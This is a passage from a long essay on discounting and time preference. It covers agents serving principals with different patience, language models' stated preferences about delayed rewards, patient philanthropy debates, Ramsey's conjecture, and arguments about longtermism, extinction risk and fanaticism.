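The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. An agent without memory can't carry out the best plan, because it can't tell from its situation whether it has already had its day of play.

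The fix that keeps Constantine and Patience to their plan also works here. At every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

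We can also express this as a change in the rewards. If the agent as a whole uses a γ of 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 on the first day to 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. To calculate these rewards, the agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective rather than its whole past, which makes the method practical for real systems.

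The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine all later choices. After ten days, work counts about 357 times as much as play, and the ratio keeps growing. A machine that serves several generations would keep following the first generation's trade-offs. Pitis objects that people's preferences change and that the present generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' wishes.

Counting the preferences of every later generation doesn't solve the problem, because if there are infinitely many generations, each with a positive weight and bounded utility, the weights must shrink so fast that some finite number of early generations decides almost everything. If the agent instead ignores time and chooses the best unchanging routine, it will work every day, even though playing on the first day and working afterwards would make the first day's decision-maker better off without making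 anyone else worse off.

### Historical discounting

Pitis's compromise, called historical discounting, lets old preferences fade. At each step, an objective's new weight is

h × (old weight × own discount factor ÷ machine's discount factor) + (1 − h) × current weight

The current weight is the one the objective would get if the machine started afresh today, and h is a number between 0 and 1. If h is 1, the first period determines the weights in all later periods, while if h is 0, the past has no influence and the agent procrastinates again. In the original example, if the machine's discount factor and h are both 0.9, the weight of play settles at 0.2 instead of falling to zero, which is still low enough to keep the agent working.

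The method makes more difference when preferences change. Suppose that over the first ten days the agent stops valuing constant play and comes to value an occasional day of play after a long break. Pitis calculates the best plan for different values of h, and its value by the first day's preferences:

| h | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
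| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With h at 0.98, later decision-makers eventually get their days off. The first day's decision-maker hardly cares what happens after 50 days and therefore loses almost nothing. The loss would be larger if that decision-maker were very patient.

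The mathematics doesn't determine h, and Pitis leaves other choices open too. Someone must set the starting weights and decide how to compare utilities between generations. The machine's own discount factor could equal the highest of the principals' factors, or the designer could choose it so that the weights always add up to 1. Under historical discounting, a higher factor makes old preferences fade faster. Pitis also asks whether there is an objectively correct time preference that a machine should apply to everyone, which would remove the conflict. Philosophers who think δ should be zero would say that there is. Pitis warns researchers not to accept an answer to these ethical questions just because it seems to work.

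### Training agents with other discount functions

A similar fix has improved agents that discount hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues trained agents to estimate future rewards with many values of γ at once and take a weighted average of the estimates, which can imitate hyperbolic discounting. But their agents used the same weights at every step, so they made each decision as if it were the first, like the procrastinator. Moghimi and colleagues multiply the weight on each estimate by its γ at every step, just as Pitis does with objectives.

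Moghimi and colleagues compared their time-consistent agents with the older method on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The time-consistent agents did better in 39 games, with an average improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. They kept a considerable advantage over a version of the older method that was also given the elapsed time. Both methods used hyperbolic discounting, so the comparison shows the benefit of consistency but doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than a constant γ. Moghimi and colleagues consider a constant γ adequate where long tasks need a lot of stabilising. Their agents, like Pitis's with h = 1, judge every later decision by the preferences they had at the start.

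The paper also shows that the effect of discounting depends on the agent's attitude to risk. In a small grid with six possible destinations, the researchers combined three levels of risk aversion with two discount functions, and each of the six combinations made a different destination best. Changing from constant to hyperbolic discounting led a risk-neutral agent to choose a nearer destination but risk-averse agents to choose a more distant one.

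### Asking language models about time

When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, the discount factor γ applies to steps within a task, such as words or actions. We can't infer from it whether the finished model would choose $1,000 now or $2,000 in five years. Researchers have tried to find out by asking models such questions.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the delayed amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and constant discounting poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better than smaller ones, although the researchers left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

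Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't establish that, because it can fall slowly or quickly. If value falls as 1/(1 + kt), with t in months, a payment in five years keeps 62% of its value when k is 0.01 but less than 2% when k is 1.

Other studies do find that models are very patient. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire about smaller, sooner and larger, later payments. People's answers gave a discount rate (k) of about 0.013 per day, and the models' rates were three to eight times lower. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today to a person and between $70 and $86 to a model. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models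 near the patient end. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had implied discount factors above 1, which would mean they preferred to be paid later.

A discount factor above 1 for money is hard to explain as a considered preference, and more direct tests suggest that many answers don't reflect a stable preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra payment rises and less willing as the delay grows. Most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern.

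Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the option that missed the deadline about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

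Developers and users can also change the answers models give. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity and raised the relative odds of long-term answers by a factor of about 3.4, though stronger changes made its writing worse. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied risk instead of time. They trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk tolerance precisely. They also found that adding a clearly inferior option could change how strongly models preferred one original option to another, though the ranking was fairly stable. Estimates of a discount rate may be similarly fragile,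 because they depend on finding the exact point at which a model is indifferent between an earlier and a later reward.

### From answers to actions

A model asked to choose between $1,000 now and a later sum receives no money and doesn't have to wait, so its answer may reflect how people write about such choices, or an assumption about interest rates, rather than anything that guides its behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues partly checked this by asking models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, as estimated from their earlier choices, just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the estimated utilities still failed to predict many of the answers.

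Advice is closer to action, because people may follow it. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated models' recommendations over a person's lifetime and found that they implied unusually high patience. But the models seemed to use rules of thumb. They recommended saving a multiple of 10% of income in 31% of cases, and when simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the models recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage. A patient planner with savings would normally use some of them to avoid such a large cut. A discount factor fitted to this advice may therefore reflect the rules of thumb more than any weighing of present against future.

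*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models choose between tasks and then required them to do the ones they picked. The models had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. The results show that models' choices can follow a pattern when they involve real work, but a preference for less tedious work isn't a preference about when rewards arrive. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of questioning affects the gap between stated and revealed preferences, so a measured gap needs careful interpretation.

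An agent's actions can also be misleading about how much it discounts the future. An agent that always takes the nearest reward may discount steeply, or it may not have worked out where its other moves would lead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a discount factor alongside separate measures of limited planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, and random lapses. Distinguishing impatience from a failure to plan matters for correcting the agent, because pointing out the later reward might change the choice of an agent that had failed to plan, but an impatient agent would still take the nearer one.

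## Being more patient than everyone else

In all these cases somebody has to choose a discount rate for a group or a machine. If Alice and Bob each manage their own money, nobody has to choose, but Alice's patience still gets more weight over time because she comes to own more of the wealth. Suppose they start with equal savings, earn the same return and have no other income. If η is 1, each does best to spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their own δ every year. If δ is 2% for Alice and 5% for Bob, her wealth grows three percentage points a year faster than his, whatever the return. After a century she owns about 95% of their combined wealth.

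### Ramsey's conjecture

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by guessing that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this for an economy where people also earn wages.

The mechanism depends on the fact that capital earns less when there is more of it. As long as it earns more than 2% a year, Alice keeps saving, which adds to the capital and pushes the return down. She stops only when the return reaches 2%. Bob discounts at 5%, so he has no reason to hold an asset that earns 2%. He spends his capital and lives on his wages, while Alice owns everything else. (His wages are at least higher than they would be if she had saved less.)

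The proof assumes that households live forever, or that each generation cares about the next as it cares about its own future. It also assumes that households' discount rates never change, that they foresee all prices, that one household is more patient than any other, and that none can borrow against future wages. As Mitra and Sorger (2013) explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Truman Bewley found a harsher outcome in an economy without that borrowing limit, where everyone except the most patient household eventually consumes nothing.

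Becker described a steady state but didn't show that the economy would reach it. When households make decisions at separate dates, such as once a year, it may never get there. Economists have constructed examples in which the economy cycles forever, or in which impatient households keep getting some capital back. Mitra and Sorger proved that if time is continuous, as it was in Ramsey's paper, the most patient household always owns all the capital after some finite date.

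The result also depends on fixed discount rates. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) lets people's patience vary with how well off they are and has households take one another's choices into account. In that model, everyone keeps some capital. Real families also pay taxes, divide fortunes among heirs and may have less patient grandchildren. The conjecture is therefore better evidence that patience tends to increase a family's share of wealth than of how wealth will eventually be distributed.

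### Two funders and one library

Alice and Bob each spend their savings on their own lives. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, instead studies a patient and an impatient funder who pay for the same public good, which benefits both whoever pays. Each has a fixed budget for the good and chooses only when to spend it.

Suppose Bob has $70,000 for the village library and Alice has $50,000. They can spend money now or invest it until a later date, when it will have doubled. The library's value at each date is the logarithm of total spending on that date (so η is 1). Alice gives both dates equal weight, while Bob gives the later date half as much weight as the earlier one.

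| | Spending now | Spending later |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ideal | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Bob's ideal | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| What they do | $70,000, all from Bob | $100,000, all from Alice |

Bob spends all his money now because he thinks the library is getting too little, while Alice spends nothing now because she thinks it is already getting too much. Either of them, as the only funder, would have divided the money between the two dates. In Trammell's full model, where spending is continuous and never has to end, even a slight difference in patience can separate the funders this completely.

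Suppose a law makes Alice spend half her fund at once. Bob responds by spending only $55,000 and saving the rest, which brings the totals to $80,000 at each date, exactly what he wanted. For Alice, the law is as bad as losing about $4,300 of her fund.

Over a longer period, Bob also gains from being the one who spends first. He knows that Alice cares too much about later years to let the library close when his money runs out. She might threaten not to step in, but he has no reason to believe her, so he can spend faster and leave more of the future to her. If δ is 5% for Bob and 1% for Alice, and η is still 1, Trammell's formulas give these dates:

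| Alice's share of the money at the start | Bob runs out, if both fix their plans at the outset | Bob runs out, if Alice must respond to his spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 years | 24 years |
| 10% | 77 years | 61 years |
| 1% | 124 years | 108 years |

Alice starts spending on the day Bob runs out of money. In the last column, total spending drops by 55% that day because Bob had been spending so quickly.

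Patience is worth most to a funder with a small share of the money. US law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. If Alice had to do the same, her money would shrink alongside Bob's and go to a library that he was already funding well. Without the rule, she could wait until the library had almost no other funding. On the same assumptions, if she started with half the total, she would give up 99.9% of her fund to escape the rule. If she started with a tenth, she would give up all but about a millionth. Trammell proves that as a patient funder's share shrinks to zero, the fraction worth giving up approaches 100%. No similar result holds for an impatient funder who faces a limit on how fast to spend.

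I would not take these percentages literally. Alice's last millionth is worth keeping only because it can grow undisturbed for about 340 years before she spends any of it, and the model contains no wars, thefts or changes in the law.

The more patient funder delays spending even on something like education, whose benefits come later. Alice might be choosing between one school today and two in 20 years, and a patient person has more reason to wait for the two. Trammell shows that, under fairly broad conditions, the funders still divide up time in this way when benefits arrive after the spending.

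### The case for giving later

Trammell (2020) concludes in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that, under standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. By the Ramsey rule, part of the market return compensates people for their impatience. A donor who doesn't discount wellbeing needs compensation only for the rising cost of helping people as they grow richer, so the rest of the return is a gain from waiting.

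In an interview about patient philanthropy on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), Trammell gives the example of a fund that earns 6% a year, of which 4% offsets the rising cost of helping people. The remaining 2% compounds, so after a century the fund can do about 6.7 times as much good as it could today. The argument requires only that other people are impatient, not that economic growth continues.

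*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies the idea to cash for the world's poor. The income that marks off the poorest tenth of humanity has grown by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, while shares have returned about 5.2% a year over 125 years. The post assumes that η is 1, but its author notes in the comments that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, sometimes uses 1.59. For a gift that is small compared with the recipients' incomes, waiting 50 years multiplies the benefit by these amounts:

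| | η = 1 | η = 1.59 |
|---|---|---|
| The fund is safe | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 1% chance each year of losing it all | 2.1 | 0.98 |

If η is 2, waiting does slightly less good than giving now even when the fund is safe.

How long a patient donor should wait before spending depends on who else is funding the cause. In the comments under *Phil Trammell*, a forum post about the interview, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor should wait about 50 years if only one other funder, equally rich but normally impatient, funds the same narrow cause. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general might have to wait a thousand years, until the fund was a large part of the world's wealth. Trammell admitted that such a fund would probably never grow that large, but still thought waiting would do the most good on average.

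### Could the recipients invest it themselves?

Bouchard (2025) published *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Bouchard sees no benefit to poor people in having a foundation invest money for them instead of giving it to them now. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, which would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century at 7% a year. If poor people received the $10 billion now, they could buy the same shares and own the $8.68 trillion themselves. If they would rather spend the money on food and medicine, that is probably because it helps them more.

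Trammell replied that the recipients discount their own future, or care less about their descendants than about themselves. He argued that donors should do what is best for both the recipients and their descendants, which means being more patient than the present generation would like. A commenter called groundsloth argued similarly that most people who will be poor in a century don't exist yet, and that their great-grandparents would spend much of any gift before it reached them. Bouchard called this kind of reasoning paternalistic.

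As with public projects, the charge is weaker when the benefits go to people who aren't born yet, because nobody alive has a claim to decide alone how much a stranger should give their great-grandchildren. But this reply can't appeal to what present recipients want, so it persuades only a donor who already thinks δ should be zero.

Another commenter, David T, argued that the poor can often earn higher returns than the stock market. In trials of cash transfers, families who bought a durable tin roof earned at least 19% a year from it, because they no longer had to replace their roofs every two years. Groundsloth answered that such gains fade between generations instead of compounding like a fund. I think both points are right. A high return that families consume is a reason to give now if the chance to help will soon be gone, but if many families will still need roofs in 50 years, a fund left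 to grow until then could buy more roofs.

### Chances that close

Bouchard also argued that saving lives will become more expensive. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million in a century, and $8.68 trillion would save only 1.16 million people.

Trammell answered that the argument for patience implies only that there is probably some later time when giving is better, not that this time is 100 years away. Bouchard's own figures illustrate this. If the fund keeps earning 7% for another 50 years, while the cost of saving a life rises by 2% a year, it could save about 12.7 million people. A 1% yearly risk of losing the fund over the whole 150 years cuts the expected number to 2.8 million, which is still more than it could save today. A 3% risk cuts it to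 about 130,000.

Some opportunities may vanish for good because other donors take them or the problem ends. Others appear only later. A donor in 1820 could not have paid for mosquito nets to prevent malaria, and did not even know about germs. Trammell therefore advises patient donors to look for moments when money has unusually lasting effects. In March 2020, he didn't think Covid-19 was such a moment, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to spend on it. A forum post on "patient vs urgent longtermism" argues that the distinction has little direct bearing on when to give. It tentatively recommends that people who focus on the very long term spend now, however patient they are.

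Waiting can also mean leaving the work to others. Jason, another commenter in the December debate, imagined someone in 1900 who wanted to promote gay rights. He thought that person might do better to save the money until attitudes began to shift. Bouchard objected that attitudes shift because somebody pays for the early campaigns, and that a donor who waits fails to count that cost. Jason replied that more money isn't always what a movement needs. Bouchard's objection is strong where early work makes later work possible. The library model is misleading in those cases because it assumes that somebody is already funding the cause.

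### Funds that fail or change their purpose

A donor can treat the risk of losing a fund as a lower return, so a 1% yearly chance of loss turns a 5.2% return into about 4.2%. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* adds that past market returns don't include the risk that a government seizes the fund or that its trustees come to want something else. Spreading the money over several funds doesn't stop either risk from lowering the average return.

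Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who says that most Western democracies already prohibit patient philanthropy. Bouchard thinks there is about a 100% chance that the remaining countries would outlaw it too if foundations grew as rich as the projections imply. Trammell replied that the argument for patience is compatible with a significant yearly risk of expropriation. That is true if the risk is constant, but it probably rises as the fund grows. In Trammell's model, a small fund should wait until it is large compared with other spending on its cause, so the risk would be highest just before the fund was due to pay out.

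Changing values are harder to guard against, because rules strict enough to bind future trustees also stop them from correcting the founder's mistakes. The plan in *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* was to learn from the histories of the Nobel Foundation, university trusts and waqfs, which are Islamic charitable endowments. Founders Pledge, an organisation that encourages entrepreneurs to give, has since set up a Patient Philanthropy Fund.

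Bouchard later described the original post as quick and casual, and complained that too many of the numbers in such arguments are guesses. Trammell thought the practical objections probably didn't outweigh the central point about impatience, but said they might. The estimates above support that caution, because two percentage points of yearly risk are enough to reverse the answer.

### Selling the present for the future

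People who differ only in patience can trade, much as people with different moral views can, so a patient person doesn't have to outlast everyone else. Suppose Alice and Bob share a holiday cottage equally, and a full year's use is worth 100 units to either of them at the time. Compared with use now, Alice gives use in ten years a weight of 0.8, and Bob gives it 0.3. She offers him 30 of her 50 units this year in return for all 50 of his in ten years. At present value, she gives up 30 units and gains 40, while he gains 30 and gives up 15.

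But in ten years, Bob will have had his extra weeks and will want to keep the rest. They can avoid relying on his promise by transferring the right to the later weeks now. Long leases do this for land. Trammell says that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can get the land from the end of the first century onward for about 10% of that price. If rents stay constant, this implies a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. The buyer has to trust the courts and the land registry for a hundred years, but doesn't have to rely on the tenant's goodwill.

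Trammell (2020) finds that a patient donor who shares a cause with less patient partners often does best to invest until the fund is large enough to subsidise the partners' later spending. Total spending on the cause can then follow the patient donor's preferred schedule.

Without courts or subsidies, the parties need another reason to keep an agreement. In the library model, both funders would prefer smoother spending to the sudden drop when Bob runs out of money. Trammell proves that they can sustain any feasible plan that both prefer to acting separately, because each knows that if either breaks the agreement, they will go back to doing so. The plan must also leave each funder enough money at every stage for this threat to deter them.

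The proof assumes that each party can watch the other's spending continuously. Governments can't do that, and voters can replace a patient government with an impatient one. Trammell notes that when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, its budget office also moved towards discounting the future more heavily. If American voters are less patient than people elsewhere, a threat of higher emissions decades from now may deter other countries but not the United States.

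## Enormous payoffs that are distant and improbable

A planner who sets δ at zero counts a life in a million years as much as a life today. Suppose humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and each living to 80. About 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion in all. Suppose also that spending $1 billion to prevent extinction would raise the chance of this future by one in a million. On average, 100 million more people would live, at a cost of $10 each. Saving a life through effective charities today costs about $5,500.

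If the same $1 billion raised the chance by only one in a billion, each extra life would cost $10,000, and the charities would be the better choice. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, and it isn't obvious that they should guide decisions at all.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend it at length, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a shorter version. The argument has roughly four premises:

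1. How much someone's wellbeing matters doesn't depend on when they live.
2. The expected number of people in the far future is enormous.
3. Some things we can do now would predictably improve the far future.
4. The best option is the one with the highest expected total value.

It follows that the best options are usually those that do most for the far future.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because most effects of an action fade or become unpredictable. Greaves and MacAskill look for states of the world that would last a very long time once they began. Extinction is the clearest example, and a stable worldwide dictatorship might be another. They also consider indirect options, such as funding research into what would help.

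Thornley's summary of the argument separates this claim about which options are best from a further claim about what we ought to do. The second is usually derived from the first by arguing that high enough stakes outweigh people's freedom to pursue their own projects. *Staking our future* (Mogensen 2019) challenges this step. Most policies that shape the far future also change who will exist, so they rarely make any particular person better off than they would otherwise have been. The duty to improve the future in this way may be weaker than the duty to help someone who already exists.

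Even if the argument succeeds, it may not require much. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism. For example, tracking asteroids might be the best use of the next billion dollars but not of the next trillion.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

The chance of extinction reduces the weight of later centuries even when δ is zero. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

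V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With r at 1%, it is worth 99.

Now suppose a project reduces this century's risk, and only this century's, by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus V for the future, which together come to v/r. The project therefore gains

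f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing this century's risk completely is worth exactly one century, whether r is 1% or 50%. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and these two effects cancel out.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this model to argue against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. Riley Harris explains in a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* that people who make this claim often also believe that the risk is high. In the opening example, about 10 billion people are born each century. If r is 20%, raising the chance of survival by one in a million lets only 50,000 more people live on average, so each additional life costs $20,000 instead of $10.

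The answer changes if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that will end, for instance because it spreads to other planets or builds AI that can protect it. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during this period, and a project reduces this century's risk by a tenth. The project is worth:

| Length of the dangerous period | If risk then falls to 1% a century | If risk then falls to 0.1% a century |
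|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2.0v | 20v |
| 5 centuries | 0.88v | 8.3v |
| 10 centuries | 0.36v | 2.8v |
| 20 centuries | 0.13v | 0.39v |
| For ever | 0.10v | 0.10v |

The values are very large only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a change is weak, at least leaving aside arguments about AI.

But even a small chance that the danger will end can greatly raise the project's expected value. A 1% chance that the case worth 20v is correct contributes 0.2v, twice what the project is worth if the risk never falls. The most hopeful scenario dominates the average, much as the lowest discount rate does when a group averages its members' valuations. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against someone who expects high risk to continue, but weaker against someone who is unsure.

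A related mistake is to confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over many. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he thinks such errors inflate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. A billion years contains 10 million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction at about 1.4 in a million per century, so a project that created even that small chance would have to make the world extraordinarily safe.

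### Influence that fades

Later events can wipe out the effect of an action even if humanity survives. If we prevent a catastrophe this century but a different one would kill everyone in 5,000 years anyway, our action makes no difference after that. Similarly, if we fail and humanity dies out, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and build a civilisation just as good.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* includes such events in two simple models. If they occur at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that our action still matters after t years is e^(−rt). This has the same form as a discount factor, although Tarsney does not give later wellbeing less weight.

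In the steady-state model, civilisation stays the same size. If a project raises the chance of a good future by p, and that future is worth v a year, the project's expected value is p × v/r. Suppose p is one in a trillion and v is 10 billion years of good life per year. In expectation, the project adds 0.01 years of life for every year its influence lasts. The total is 1 year of life if r is 1%, 100 years if r is 0.01%, and 10,000 years if r is 0.0001%.

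In the cubic-growth model, civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed in every direction, so its size grows with the cube of time. The expected value is then roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Making r ten times smaller multiplies the value by about 10,000, compared with 10 in the steady-state model.

Tarsney compares a donation to prevent extinction with a donation that helps people now. In the steady-state model, preventing extinction is better only if r is below roughly one in 100 million per year. In the cubic-growth model, an r of roughly one in 10,000 per year is low enough. The case for longtermism can therefore hold despite the problem of prediction, but it may then depend on a small probability that humanity will settle much of the galaxy.

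### Effects nobody can foresee

These models assume that we know whether an action helps or harms. Critics object that we are often clueless about this. If Ann stops to give a stranger directions, she slightly changes when he gets home, and that might change which children he has and who all their descendants are.

Greaves and MacAskill call this simple cluelessness. Ann has no more reason to think that giving directions will lead to a future tyrant than to think that refusing will. These possibilities cancel out, so she can act on the effects she foresees.

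The cases are harder when we have reasons on both sides. Research into AI safety may prevent a disaster, but it may also make powerful systems easier to sell and so speed up their development. Suppose a project will change the chance of extinction by one in a million, and we aren't sure in which direction. With 100 trillion lives at stake, a 51% chance that it reduces the risk means it saves 2 million lives on average. A 49% chance means it loses 2 million on average, and nobody can reliably tell 51% from 49% in such a case.

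A planner could use a best guess, but the choice would then depend on an almost arbitrary number. The planner could instead accept that any figure from 49% to 51% is reasonable, and call the project better only if it is better at every such figure. The project and doing nothing then cannot be ranked against each other, just as some plans could not be ranked when a group required agreement at every discount rate.

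Defenders of longtermism reply that the objection applies to ordinary charity too. Saving children from malaria changes the size of later populations, and through them the economy, the climate and politics. If these effects make the total impact of an action impossible to judge, we can't say that malaria nets are better than research into AI safety, or even that they do more good than harm. Anyone who ignores the unforeseeable effects of nets needs to justify doing so.

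Another reply is to choose projects that seem more clearly beneficial. Tracking asteroids is a good candidate, although technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. In a forum version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney adds the more general worry that it is hard to find anyone in history who successfully predicted the effects of their choices even a few centuries ahead. I find the reply about ordinary charity convincing, but it shows that the problem is more widespread without solving it.

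### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Suppose we do know the probabilities, and they are tiny. In an example from Harris's summary of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson, a donor has £1,500. One charity would spend it on mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. If success would be valuable enough, the second charity has the higher expected value.

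Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of any modest good. The firefighting robot faced a similar problem with a moral theory it was almost certain was false, but here the uncertainty is about facts.

Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose Ann can save ten lives for certain. Someone offers her a 99% chance of saving 100 instead, then a 98.01% chance of saving 1,000, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the number of lives by ten and her chance of success by 0.99. Each seems reasonable on its own, but after 2,000 exchanges she has given up ten certain lives for a chance of about one in 540 million of saving an enormous number.

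Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every way of valuing uncertain prospects has at least one of these flaws:

- *Recklessness.* Ann gives up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain.
- *Timidity.* At some point she refuses an exchange, and no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for the tiny extra risk.
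- *Non-transitivity.* She thinks each prospect is better than the one before it, but doesn't think the last is better than the first.

Giving up transitivity exposes her to the same losses as the man with the three computers. Timidity is sometimes silly in everyday life. Tomi Francis's summary of the paradox gives the example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops. Recklessness lets other people exploit her. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises her an astronomical reward in exchange for her wallet. If she believes that larger promises don't become proportionately less credible, the stranger can always promise enough to persuade her.

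*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Someone who rejects it must turn down exchanges like Ann's that seem clearly worthwhile. They may also have to accept a 1% cut in their chance of success in exchange for a larger prize when success is nearly certain, but refuse the same proportional cut when success is unlikely, even if the prize grows by the same proportion. If they treat both cases alike, their ranking of options becomes absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Wilkinson also objects that their choices can depend on remote events they can't affect, and that they may have to ignore a ranking they know they would reach if they learned more.

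### Capping value or ignoring small chances

One way to avoid fanaticism is to use a bounded utility function, which has a ceiling that no amount of good can exceed. Suppose the utility of a world that contains V units of wellbeing is V/(V + 100), which never reaches 1. If the world starts with nothing, ten certain units have a utility of about 0.09. A gamble that yields nothing if it fails can't have an expected utility higher than its probability of success, so a 5% chance of any prize, however large, is worse than the ten certain units.

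This rule makes choices depend on remote events, which Wilkinson objects to. Suppose ancient Egyptians and other people in the past have already enjoyed 1,000 units. Adding ten units for certain now increases the utility of the world by only 0.0008, while a 5% chance of another 1,000 adds 0.0022, so the gamble becomes the better choice. A planner would therefore need to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do for people in the future.

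A planner could instead treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Suppose a manufacturer ignores any chance below one in a million and sells 10 million heaters, each with a one-in-two-million chance of killing its owner. If it considers each heater separately, it ignores the danger every time, although it should expect about five deaths. The chance of at least one death is over 99%, so it can't ignore the danger if it considers all the heaters together. The result depends on how the planner groups the decisions, a problem that also affected bargaining between moral theories.

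Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* argues, according to a summary, that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but doesn't undermine the case for longtermism. For example, one donor has almost no chance of preventing extinction, but extinction itself may not be very unlikely, and many donors together might reduce the risk noticeably.

### Growth against extinction

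In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies a choice where the enormous payoff might come soon. He imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society decides how long to use it. If humanity survives, consumption stays at the level it had reached when society stopped using the system.

US officials value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, using the AI for another year brings an expected loss equivalent to 6% of consumption. It also raises consumption by 10%, so it is worthwhile. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss and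 the gain are then equal.

The stopping point depends heavily on η:

| η | Best length of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

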